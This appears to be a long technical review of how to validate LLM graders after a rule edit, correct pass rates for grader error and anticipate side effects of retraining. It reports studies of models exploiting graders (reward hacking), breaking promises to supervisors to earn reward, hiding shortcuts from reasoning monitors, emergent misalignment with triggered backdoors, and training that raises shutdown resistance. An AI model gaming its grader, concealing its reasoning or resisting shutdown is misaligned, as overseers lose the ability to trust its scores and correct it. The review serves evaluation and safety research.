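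Adding a new check for every problem can also make the grader reject too many good responses, even when no single check looks bad. If a response has to pass ten checks, and each wrongly fails 5% of good responses, only about 60% of good responses pass all ten (0.95¹⁰), assuming the errors are independent.

Asgari and colleagues suggest a way to decide which checks to keep. For each response that fails, they divide the responsibility equally among the checks that failed it. A check's share of the bad responses counts in its favor, and its share of the good ones counts against it. If the apology check is the only one to fail a certain refusal, deleting it would let that refusal through. In the experiments, models often deleted useful checks. Of the 186 they deleted, 78 were the only check to catch some flawed report, and only 2 had ever failed a correct one.

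Han and Kim cite a 2026 study by Huynh and colleagues on which edits improve a grader's agreement with people. Representative examples, added context and a separate grader call for each criterion tended to help, while more complicated rubrics reduced agreement.

The revised grader then has to pass a check against fresh expert labels, because repeatedly adjusting a rubric to fit the same 50 cases overfits it to them. Even a fresh set can miss problems on systems it doesn't include. In one of Asgari and colleagues' tests, a revision changed no verdict on the labeled reports from four systems, so their regression check accepted it. But on eight other systems, the pass rate for correct reports had fallen from 95.8% to 70.8%.

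### Correcting a pass rate for grader error

Once a developer knows the grader's error rates, they can estimate what share of responses really complies. Let θ be that true share and q the share that the grader passes. The grader passes some compliant responses correctly and some noncompliant ones by mistake, so

q = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

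Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models used as graders.

Suppose that retraining failed and the model still apologizes in 90% of hard refusals, so that θ is 0.10. The grader still follows the old rule. It passes 90% of the refusals that apologize and only 10% of those that don't, which makes both its sensitivity and its specificity 0.10 under the new rule. The observed pass rate is 0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.82. A developer who sees 82% might well conclude that the edit worked. The correction gives

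(0.82 + 0.10 − 1) / (0.10 + 0.10 − 1) = −0.08 / −0.80 = 0.10

The formula recovers the true 10%, but a negative denominator means that the grader's verdicts are negatively correlated with the expert labels. The developer should repair the grader before using any of its scores, especially as rewards.

A half-updated grader is harder to correct for. Say it passes 90% of plain refusals and 70% of those that apologize, so its specificity is 0.30. If 20% of the model's refusals comply with the new rule, the grader passes 74%. The correction gives 0.04 / 0.20 = 0.20, which is right again, but it is now very sensitive to error in the specificity estimate. If the estimate of 0.30 comes from 50 labeled refusals, the true value could plausibly be from 0.17 to 0.43. At 0.43 the corrected pass rate would be 52%, and at 0.17 it would be below zero.

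*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of this instability when the denominator is small. Having very few labels can cause the same problem. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one specificity estimate was based on three labels, and three of the four rates corrected with it were negative.

The denominator also determines how much of a real change the grader can show. If its error rates are the same for both models, then

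q(new) − q(old) = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × (θ(new) − θ(old))

With the half-updated grader, a true improvement of 80 points appears as 16. A similarly weak grader on self-harm replies would make a 10-point loss appear as 2, which most developers would dismiss as noise.

### How many labels to collect

Lee and colleagues give an example of a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, applied to an unlimited number of test responses. If the grader passes 30% of them, about 200 labels narrow the 95% confidence interval to less than 10 percentage points. This example is favorable because the grader would pass 30% even if the model never complied, so the interval stops at zero on one side. If the grader passes 60%, their formula gives an interval about 18 points wide with the same 200 labels. In their tests on real votes between chatbots, the intervals were 18 to 27 points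 wide.

Smaller sets can still expose a broken grader, but they can't show that a grader is good, because one that makes no mistakes on 30 labeled responses could still have a true error rate of almost 10%. This limit applies separately to compliant and noncompliant responses, and to each criterion. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) describes a software tool that doesn't report any statistics with fewer than 15 human labels. Arawjo also warns against running significance tests on raw grader scores, however well the grader agrees with people. For many measures of agreement on numeric scores, false positives were most likely when agreement was almost perfect.

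*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) shows that a study uses human ratings more efficiently when it collects more of them where the grader's scores predict them poorly. For the apology edit, those cases would probably be near-apologies. But a gold set full of hard cases makes the grader look worse than it is on ordinary responses, so the developer shouldn't use error rates from that set directly in the correction. The developer needs to estimate them from a random sample of real responses or weight the hard cases by how often they occur.

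That sample should include outputs from both models, because the grader's error rates may differ between them. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses error rates from 164 labeled pairs of review comments to correct a grader's verdicts on 65,704 pairs, and notes that this assumes the error rates are the same throughout. The assumption is riskier after a rule edit. The old model's refusals mostly use "I'm sorry", which is easy to grade, while the new model's may often use "I'm afraid" and "unfortunately". A grader could be 98% accurate on the old model and 80% on the new one, and training against that grader can widen the gap.

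## Why the grader that trained the model cannot be its only test

Suppose the developer has repaired the grader, which now matches expert labels on 98% of the old model's hard refusals. The developer then uses it both as the reward for retraining and to score the retrained model. The retrained model can get a perfect score even if most of its refusals still break the new rule.

### How training finds the grader's mistakes

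The argument has three premises:

1. The grader makes some errors, and some of them follow a pattern, such as always passing a certain phrase.
2. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more common, whether they follow the rule or only exploit an error.
3. A test that uses the same grader repeats the same errors.

The grader's score can therefore rise without any improvement in behavior. The grader also agrees with experts less often on the new model's responses than on the old model's, because training has made the responses it misjudges more common.

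For example, suppose experts count "I regret that I can't help" as an apology, but the grader doesn't. This is its only mistake. Here are 100 invented hard refusals from each model:

| Refusal contains | Old model | New model | Experts | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry" | 90 | 0 | fail | fail |
| "I regret that" | 2 | 60 | fail | pass |
| no apology | 8 | 40 | pass | pass |

The grader agrees with the experts on 98 of the 100 old refusals but only 40 of the 100 new ones. Its pass rate rises from 10% to 100%, while real compliance rises from 8% to 40%. Correcting the pass rate with the old model's error rates still gives 100%, because the correction uses the grader's specificity on the old model, 98% (90/92), and its specificity on the new model is zero.

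Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a grader's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. They define reward hacking as training in which the average bias grows while the average true quality stays level or falls. The apology example is milder because compliance does improve, but the grader still overstates the improvement almost threefold.

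### When the overlap matters less

If the grader misjudges a random 5% of responses, regardless of their wording, no phrase earns extra reward, so the model can't learn to exploit the errors. Overly strict grading can also be harmless. If the grader wrongly fails "Unfortunately, I can't help with that", the model will learn to avoid the phrase, and a plain refusal works just as well.

Training may also end before the model learns to exploit an error in the grader. Wang and colleagues tested this by planting known errors. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, and added a bonus to its reward whenever a response had a certain feature, such as particular words, a fixed format or praise for itself. The model began exploiting the bonus between steps 68 and 478 in six of eight runs. It never did in the other two, though Wang and colleagues suspect it might have with longer training.

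The model began exploiting a bonus sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers. On instruction-following tasks, it began exploiting the bonus for particular words at step 116. It didn't begin exploiting the bonus for self-praise until step 478, because self-praise was more common in bad answers. "I regret that" fits naturally into a refusal, so a model would probably start exploiting that error early in training. It would be less likely to exploit an error that affects only refusals written as a table.

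### Measured gaps between graders

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much a grader's accuracy matters. They trained a model on medical and science questions using either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models from different companies graded the same responses with the same rubrics. Before training, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of the medical criteria, and the stronger one agreed on 92.1%.

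Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training grader had just begun to credit and calculated the share that the whole panel rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend. A more accurate grader reduced the problem a lot, but some of the apparent gains were still false.

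*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores two graders gave a model during training. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward. Every 20 steps, it and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also graded responses to a separate medical benchmark. Both scores rose until about step 240. Then the stronger grader's score fell from its peak of 31.2%, while GPT-4o-mini's kept climbing to 72%. The gap widened from 29 to 44 points.

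A constant difference in strictness cannot explain this, because a grader that always scores 10 points too low would lower the whole curve without turning a rise into a fall. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger grader's errors might change as the responses change. They therefore examined the responses and the wrongly credited criteria, and found signs of template-like shortcuts.

They reduced the problem by randomly leaving out some of the rubric's criteria at each training step, so that no single shortcut earned a reward every time. On science questions, leaving out about half the criteria raised the stronger grader's average score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%, but the training grader's score was still 29.5 points higher.

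*OPD Before RL* (2026) describes such a shortcut. During training, a model increasingly claimed that its responses satisfied the rubric, even when they lacked the required derivation or explanation, and the grader could still give them high marks. By step 600, all eight responses received full marks on 41.2% of prompts, so the rubric score could no longer be used to distinguish them.

These experiments mostly used small models and cheap graders. But developers have a reason to use cheap graders in training, because they must grade every response at every step. Yang and colleagues' stronger grader cost 20 times as much.

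### Human and automated scores for rule-based rewards

Mu and colleagues acknowledge that their main safety test overlaps with the training signal because it uses the same propositions. They used new prompts and left out the fitted weights, but note that the errors could still be correlated. In response, they cite the grader's high accuracy on their gold set, which only partly answers the concern because that set consists of synthetic responses rather than outputs of models trained on that reward.

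The blinded human evaluation is better evidence. Researchers who knew the policy well labeled responses in random order without seeing which model had written them. They compared a model trained only to be helpful, a model also trained on human safety labels, and a model trained with rule-based rewards. These are the scores from people and from the automated grader, in percent:

| Model | No unsafe content: people | Grader | No needless refusal: people | Grader | Combined (F1): people | Grader |
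|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful only | 93.6 | 87.0 | 98.1 | 97.8 | 95.8 | 92.1 |
| Human labels | 100.0 | 99.0 | 84.7 | 84.4 | 91.7 | 91.1 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3 | 94.0 | 97.0 | 95.0 | 97.1 | 94.4 |

People and the grader rank the models in the same order on all three measures. If the rule-based model had learned to exploit the grader, the grader should score it too high, but the grader's scores are all lower than people's, by up to 6.7 points. However, the two evaluations used different prompts, and harder prompts in the automated one could have hidden some inflation. Relative changes are easier to compare. Rule-based rewards cut the helpful-only model's rate of unsafe responses by 57% in the human evaluation and by 54% in the automated one.

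The human evaluation included 353 prompts, which is too few to settle the closest comparison. The rule-based model's combined score is 1.3 points above the helpful-only model's, but the standard errors are 0.7 and 0.8, so that lead could be chance. The 5.4-point lead over the model trained on human labels is much clearer.

In another test, Mu and colleagues had three automated graders score responses to the same 790 unsafe prompts. The model trained with rule-based rewards avoided unsafe content in 96.0% of responses according to the training propositions, and in 95.2% according to Llama Guard 2, an outside safety classifier. Again, there is little sign that the model had learned to exploit its training grader. The size of the improvement is much less certain. The helpful-only model scored 69.3% on the training propositions and 85.7% on Llama Guard 2, so rule-based rewards appear to add 26.7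 points by the first measure and 9.5 by the second.

The published human scores don't cover refusal style, which the apology edit changes. Mu and colleagues measured style only with the propositions they had used in training.

### When a penalty reaches the model's reasoning

Developers can also damage a check by accidentally training on it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers search this text for signs of shortcuts, such as exploiting a loophole in a test instead of solving the task. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the written reasoning.

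*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Hacking-related terms appeared 61% less often in the model's reasoning, so a developer who searched only the reasoning would have concluded that shortcuts were becoming rarer. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If both measures count the same events, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common.

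In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the decline, although the affected run was small and not part of any production model. After a rule edit, a developer should check which text the training grader was given before treating the model's reasoning as independent evidence.

### Models that learn what graders reward

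The model in the apology example exploits one grader's mistake. A model could also learn a more general strategy of working out what a grader is likely to reward and then doing it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking. Replacing the grader may not expose it, because the model can adapt to what the new grader seems likely to reward.

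Reward-seeking is hard to detect because graders usually reward what developers want. To separate seeking reward from doing what developers want, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader rewarded completing tasks at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed this. The documents described only what the grader rewarded and what the leadership wanted, so the models could not simply imitate other models' behavior.

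Each copy then received a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool. It could keep the promise or break it to complete the task. Højmark and colleagues tried this with an early and a late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3, from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training:

| Checkpoint | Breaks promise: grader rewards completion | Breaks promise: grader rewards honesty |
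|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the documents grew from 16 to 78 points. A second task, about falsifying reports, showed the same pattern. Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Over four checkpoints, the models increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference, but their choices changed little when the conflict was between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership.

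The late checkpoint might have absorbed the documents better. Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations and found that none adequately accounted for the results, but they can't rule out that some unnoticed feature of the documents favored one side. The increase was also weaker on some coding tasks. Because the run had no safety training, we can't tell from the numbers how often a released model would behave this way. But the results suggest that the apology edit could fail by making the model stop apologizing on prompts that resemble a test of refusals while it still apologizes elsewhere.

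### What each independent check misses

Using a different grader model for the final test takes little extra work, and it catches errors that only the first one makes. But graders often share weaknesses. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type and found nearly the same proportions of each type for the weak and the strong grader. For example, both gave credit for a requirement with several parts when the response met only some of them.

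Wang and colleagues' results show how a different evaluator can miss hacking. The model trained with a bonus for self-praise scored 23.7% on an instruction-following benchmark, compared with 33.3% for a model trained without the bonus. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of responses, the model trained with the bonus scored slightly higher. Wang and colleagues suggest that the evaluator may give higher scores for the same features that the training grader rewarded.

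A different grader that uses the same rubric also has the rubric's gaps. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the strong grader, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when judging by the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when judging without it. Training had made the responses more complete, but also wordier and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things a response should contain, and very little to correctness or to things it should leave out.

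A separately written rubric might penalize those faults, but it can have the same imbalance. Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and 76.1% of the weight still goes to things a response should contain. And if both rubric writers think "I regret that" isn't an apology, both graders will pass a response that uses it.

Experts can check the changed responses directly by labeling the new model's outputs. In the apology example, experts who labeled 50 random refusals from the new model would find about 30 that say "I regret that". But if the developer uses those labels to fix the grader and trains again, the next model's outputs will need new labels, because that model may have learned from a different error in the grader.

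Human labelers also make mistakes that follow a pattern. Some of Mu and colleagues' annotators favored self-harm replies that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped people in other regions.

A blinded human comparison does not need the grader or the rubric, so it might reveal that self-harm replies have become colder even if no criterion mentions warmth. It works less well for testing the edited rule, because reviewers can recognize the new model's hard refusals by the missing apology.

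All of these checks can miss reward-seeking if their prompts look like tests. A developer could look for it by having experts label responses from ordinary use, or by repeating Højmark and colleagues' experiment with conflicting documents about whether graders reward apologies.

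## How training on one rule shifts behaviors it did not target

Even if the grader never made a mistake, the apology edit could make the self-harm replies cold, because retraining changes weights that the model also uses for other kinds of replies.

### Four sources of collateral shift

A collateral shift can come from several sources, which leave different patterns in the test results.

The model may learn a broader version of the new rule, such as never apologizing. Other behaviors then shift in the same direction as the edit, usually most strongly on prompts that resemble the training prompts. Apologies might disappear from hard refusals, become rarer when the model admits a mistake, and remain in the apology letters it drafts for users.

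Training may also change a behavior because the model associates it with the trained one. Curt people rarely apologize, so a model trained not to apologize may become curt in other ways. To test for this, a developer can train a second copy of the original model for equally long on an unrelated rule, such as one about formatting tables. If only the model trained not to apologize becomes curt, association is a likely cause.

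New training can also partly undo the effects of earlier training, which researchers call forgetting. The affected behaviors move back toward those of an earlier checkpoint or of the base model (the model as it was after pretraining). Mixing some of the old training data into the new run should reduce this shift.

Finally, some shifts follow almost any further training, whatever the rule. A developer can detect this drift with a placebo run, which continues training from the same checkpoint for the same number of steps but without the edit. A shift that appears equally in both runs did not come from the new rule. Forgetting can contribute to drift, so a shift may show the patterns of both.

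*Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) describes an experiment that raised the reward for certain formatting and continued training for 400 steps from three starting points. The extra formatting, measured as the difference from placebo runs, grew quickly and then leveled off.

The experiment also varied the penalty for drifting from the starting model, which developers might hope would limit changes in other behaviors. Doubling the penalty reduced the edit's final effect by about 27%, rather than the 50% expected in theory, and didn't slow the initial change. These figures are for the behavior the reward targeted, so they don't measure how well the penalty protects other behaviors.

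### How a reward spreads traits it does not mention

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, has the model write several responses to the same prompt. The grader scores them, and each response gets an advantage:

advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Features that the positive-advantage responses share also become more common, including ones the rule did not target.

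Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that this process follows the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. For any trait that can be judged from the text of a response,

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Here T is the average level of the trait, s is the trait's score in one response, and ω is that response's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. If responses with more of the trait tend to gain probability, the covariance is positive and T rises, even if the reward does not score the trait.

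For example, suppose that midway through the apology training, half of the model's hard refusals still apologize. The grader checks only for apologies, and the next update multiplies the probability of each plain refusal by 1.5 and of each apologetic one by 0.5. Here are 100 invented refusals:

| Hard refusal | Before | ω | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| apology, warm | 40 | 0.5 | 20 |
| apology, curt | 10 | 0.5 | 5 |
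| no apology, warm | 20 | 1.5 | 30 |
| no apology, curt | 30 | 1.5 | 45 |

Warm refusals fall from 60 to 50, although the grader did not score warmth. The covariance gives the same drop: (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1.5) − 0.6 = −0.10.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation by training a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question included an answer suggested by the user, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time, the trained models followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. Agreeing with the user had coincided with being correct during training, so training reinforced agreement too. The equation closely matched the measured change.

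In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each, the reward stayed the same while the correlation between a trait and quality varied. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative. It couldn't spread if no response showed it to begin with.

Calculating ω requires the weights from after the update, so the equation alone can only explain a shift afterward, not forecast it. A developer can get a rough forecast by scoring a sample of the old model's responses for compliance with the edited rule and for other traits. If the plain refusals in the sample are curter than the apologetic ones, the update will probably make the model curter. The forecast works best for prompts like those in training. How far the shift spreads to self-harm conversations depends on how the model generalizes.

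Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, addresses the same problem with a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can test explanations of why a trait spread. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. Working out what the grader rewards can help a model on both hard refusals and coding tasks, while a habit that earns reward only in hard refusals gains nothing from coding tasks.

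*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which sufficiently diverse training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at the start. By this reasoning, a patch run on hard refusals alone should favor reward-seeking less than a full rerun does. But such a narrow run also does nothing to reinforce apologizing in other situations.

The evidence that reinforcement learning makes real models seek reward is mixed. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate Højmark and colleagues' o3 experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect.

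### Measuring spillover across 24 traits

In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) increased one trait at a time in a model and then measured all 24 traits in their study, including agreeableness, sycophancy, power-seeking, caring about the user, and complying with harmful requests. They call the shifts in the other traits spillover. They tested Qwen3.5-9B, its base model, and the larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B.

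Hunter and colleagues increased traits in four ways. Two of these, a system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the conversation) and eight examples in the prompt, leave the weights unchanged. The other two were supervised fine-tuning on 50 example responses and up to 15 steps of GRPO with a grader's score for the trait as the reward. To make shifts on different traits comparable, they converted the grader's scores to log-odds and divided them by their standard deviation.

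The other traits typically moved about a quarter as far as the trained one. Runs that moved the trained trait further also tended to cause more spillover.

#### Drift and neutral training

As a control, Hunter and colleagues trained three copies of each model on data that they built in the same way but designed to convey no trait in particular. On Qwen3.5-9B, this neutral training shifted traits about half as much as typical spillover. They also calculated drift, which they define as the average shift in a trait across all the supervised runs that targeted something else. Three traits in Qwen3.5-9B moved as follows:

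| Trait | Drift | Shift after neutral training |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to be sentient | +0.72 | +0.15 |
| Complies with harmful requests | +0.56 | +0.15 |
| Cares about the user | −0.99 | −0.34 |

In this model, supervised training on many different traits made replies colder and refusals less frequent, so a developer who saw both shifts after the apology edit could wrongly blame the missing apologies. Neutral training produced the same shifts, but only a fifth to a third as large, so something else that the trait runs had in common must account for the rest. Any data with strongly expressed attitudes may push the model in this direction.

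Forgetting probably explains part of the drift, as further training seems to have partly undone what post-training had taught. Across the 24 traits, drift in Qwen3.5-9B correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the base model and the finished one, and still at 0.72 after Hunter and colleagues allowed for scores generally moving toward the middle of the scale.

#### What predicted the spillover

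Hunter and colleagues then tried several ways of predicting the spillover from supervised fine-tuning. They scored each with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the predictor puts all the shifts in the right order and 0 if its order is unrelated to the real one:

| Predictor | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 |
| Drift | 0.58 |
| A system prompt asking for the trait | 0.58 |
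| GRPO on the same trait | 0.42 |
| Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 (best versions) | about 0.35 |
| Neutral training | 0.34 |
| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |
| The models' forecasts about themselves | 0.24 |
| The reversed measurement | 0.18 |

The drift predictor does not take into account which trait the developer trained. For example, it predicts that training on apologies will affect sycophancy exactly as much as training on other traits does on average. Its correlation of 0.58 means that it accounts for about a third of the variation in the ranks (0.58² ≈ 0.34). Claude Opus 5.5's forecasts accounted for only about an eighth, even though it had access to the definitions, questions and grading instructions for every trait.

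Choosing tests by guesswork is much like what Claude did. A team changing a rule about apologies thinks of related behaviors and tests warmth, politeness and refusals. Those tests are worth running, but the study suggests that the behaviors that shifted in the team's previous updates are a better guide, even if those updates had nothing to do with apologies. It is probably best to test widely and use guesses only to add cases.

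System prompts predicted the spillover just as well as drift did, and they need no training. Before retraining, a developer could use a system prompt to tell the old model not to apologize in hard refusals and see which other behaviors change. But this is a rough guide, because Qwen3.5-9B and Nemotron both resisted a system prompt that asked them to comply with harmful requests, while supervised fine-tuning raised compliance.

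#### Why the reverse measurement often fails

The reversed measurement is based on the assumption that if training on trait A shifts trait B, training on B will shift A similarly. If this were reliable, a developer worried about cold self-harm replies could train one deliberately cold model, see which other traits changed, and edit those traits with care. The reversed measurement predicted spillover fairly well for GRPO, with a correlation of 0.56, but was almost useless for supervised fine-tuning, where the correlation was 0.18. For example, supervised training on honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, but training on narcissism barely changed honesty and humility (−0.08).

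The Price equation may explain the difference. If GRPO increases each response's probability in proportion to its score on trait A, the change in trait B is proportional to the covariance of A and B, which stays the same when A and B are swapped. Supervised fine-tuning instead uses examples from outside the model. Hunter and colleagues generated most of theirs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the examples of humility may reflect other habits of that model that the examples of narcissism don't.

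A separate experiment, on an earlier version of their data, supports the idea that it matters which model writes the training responses. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on responses from three other models, without asking for any trait. Its traits clearly moved toward the writer's for two of those models, but no more than chance would predict for the third. So if a developer has another model write the new refusals, the trained model may also pick up some of the writer's manner.

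Spillover from GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and spillover from supervised fine-tuning correlated at only 0.42, so records of past supervised updates are less useful for predicting spillover from a reinforcement learning update than from another supervised update.

#### Harmless traits that raised harmful ones

In all three models, supervised training on several harmless traits raised worrying ones. Training on cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 on average and made the models less agreeable and less caring. Correlations between traits in people would predict the opposite. Training on rule-based ethics raised self-preservation by 0.57, and training models to claim sentience raised it by 1.10.

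Training on cooperation doesn't explain all of the 0.84, because compliance also drifted upward in Qwen3.5-9B after training on other traits. Hunter and colleagues ran each combination only once, so individual results might change if the runs were repeated. The general pattern is more reliable, since spillover was similar across the three models and a second grader mostly agreed with the first.

These runs used training data for only one trait, with no other data to keep other behaviors from changing. A real patch run would usually mix in other prompts, so it might change those behaviors less.

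### Harmful training data and well-meant edits

In the best-known example of such a shift, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, deliberately fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. They then asked it eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would wish for. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, including some that called for AI to enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

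Two control models did not become misaligned. One was trained on secure code, and the other on the same insecure code but with the user asking for it for a computer security class. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause misalignment. The misaligned model seems to have learned something broader from answers that deceived the user, perhaps that it was the kind of assistant that harms people.

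In another version, the training data contained insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The trained model gave misaligned answers only when the trigger was present, so tests without the trigger would have missed the misalignment.

A plain refusal doesn't deceive anyone, so these results give little reason to expect the apology edit to produce a malicious model. But they suggest that a model can generalize from what its examples imply about the speaker. "I can't help with that" might come from someone businesslike or from someone who doesn't care. A developer could reduce the ambiguity by including examples in which the same assistant is kind, such as replies about self-harm that still include an apology.

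Studies of harmless training are more relevant to a rule edit. Hunter and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Qi and colleagues, which found that even benign fine-tuning data can weaken a model's safety training, though less than harmful data does. *Behavioral Couplings* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Ibrahim and colleagues in which training models to respond more warmly made them more sycophantic. The apology edit trains in the opposite direction, so some of its side effects might be welcome.

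Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 partly on a dataset of business skills and discovered after release that the data had made the model less honest. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) note in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* that the dataset looked like ordinary training data, with no apparent connection to honesty.

Training can also improve behaviors it did not target. When OpenAI mixed a small amount of data on traits such as honesty and openness to correction into a broader reinforcement learning run, the model improved on a range of alignment-related behaviors. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, replicated the main results on GPT-OSS-20B but found much weaker effects on other models. They suspect that their synthetic data wasn't good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

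None of these experiments removed apologies from refusals, so a developer can't use them to estimate how large the side effects of that edit would be. They do show that an update made with harmless intentions can still change behaviors it did not target.

### Links that stay hidden until training

To study how associations between behaviors form, Hahm and colleagues invented characters with two unrelated behaviors each. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having human friends. The researchers generated 1,000 documents about each character, such as encyclopedia entries and short stories, and trained models on them along with ordinary web text. They then trained the models on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only one of the two behaviors.

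Models trained on only the documents (the first stage) or only the second stage showed no sign of the second behavior. Models that went through both stages showed it in 23 to 93% of responses, depending on the character and the model. For example, one model was trained in the second stage only to explain science like a rubber duck, but it also told users to let their friendships fade.

The effect depended on which behavior the second stage taught. Another character is an alien who studies quantum mechanics in order to conquer humanity. After training on an interest in quantum mechanics, the model often said that it wanted to conquer humanity. It said so 10% of the time after training on an interest in chemistry, and never after training on an interest in AI. Across all the characters, similar but unrelated training brought out the second behavior at most 10% of the time, which points to association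 rather than drift.

Two behaviors can also become linked through a third. Hahm and colleagues added documents about a character who discourages friendships and recommends whisky. Training on the rubber-duck style then led the model to recommend whisky in 64% of responses. No document had mentioned both the style and whisky, so searching the training data for documents that contained both would have missed the link.

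Some developers now train models on documents that describe the character they want. If those documents always present apologies and kindness together, an edit to one could affect the other. But Hahm and colleagues made their links unusually explicit. For example, they described one character as loving owls and acacia trees, and wrote that anyone who prefers another animal also prefers another tree. Ordinary text rarely connects two behaviors this explicitly, so links in practice may be weaker.

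Hahm and colleagues revealed the links with a system prompt, without a second stage of training. When they told the models to show the first behavior, the second appeared in 45 to 56% of responses, compared with none in models that hadn't seen the documents. This gives some support to testing a new rule in the old model's system prompt before retraining. The researchers could also train the second behavior away in advance, after which it stayed at 0%, but this works only for links that someone has already found.

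### Predicting side effects from the training data

Choosing tests would be much easier if a developer could predict the side effects of new training examples by reading them. Ye and colleagues built a large collection of datasets for studying this problem. They used automated search to find or write sets of about 150 ordinary-looking questions and answers that gave a model an unrelated behavior. They checked each set by fine-tuning Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, on it and measuring whether the behavior became more common.

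The search produced 6,575 such datasets for eight behaviors, including resisting shutdown, threatening the user and writing as if in the nineteenth century. One dataset contains everyday questions with no sign of distress, yet the model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies. A developer checking the apology edit could easily miss an effect like this, since nothing in the data suggests a link to apologies.

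Ye and colleagues then asked machine learning researchers to read some of the data and choose which of the eight behaviors it would cause. After excluding four people who failed an attention check, they had 168 predictions from 21 researchers. They gave the same task to a frontier model, GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Scoring | Chance | Researchers | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any behavior the dataset caused counts | 50% | 63% | 86% |
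| Only the behavior the search aimed for counts | 12.5% | 21% | 57% |

Chance is so high in the first row because many datasets caused several behaviors. 67% of them made the model more likely to resist shutdown, so someone who gave that answer every time would have scored higher than the researchers. Most of the model's additional correct answers in the first row also came from choosing that answer. Ye and colleagues think these datasets made the small model more willing to engage with questions about shutdown, which it had previously answered with disclaimers and stock refusals. That looks more like drift than a specific effect of each dataset.

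The 57% in the second row is therefore better evidence that the model can find a particular side effect, and it is well above chance. But choosing from eight options is easier than a developer's task, because the developer has no list that includes the right answer. When Claude had to predict shifts across all 24 traits in the study by Hunter and colleagues, its forecasts were only moderately useful. Ye and colleagues also found that larger models weren't always better at these predictions.

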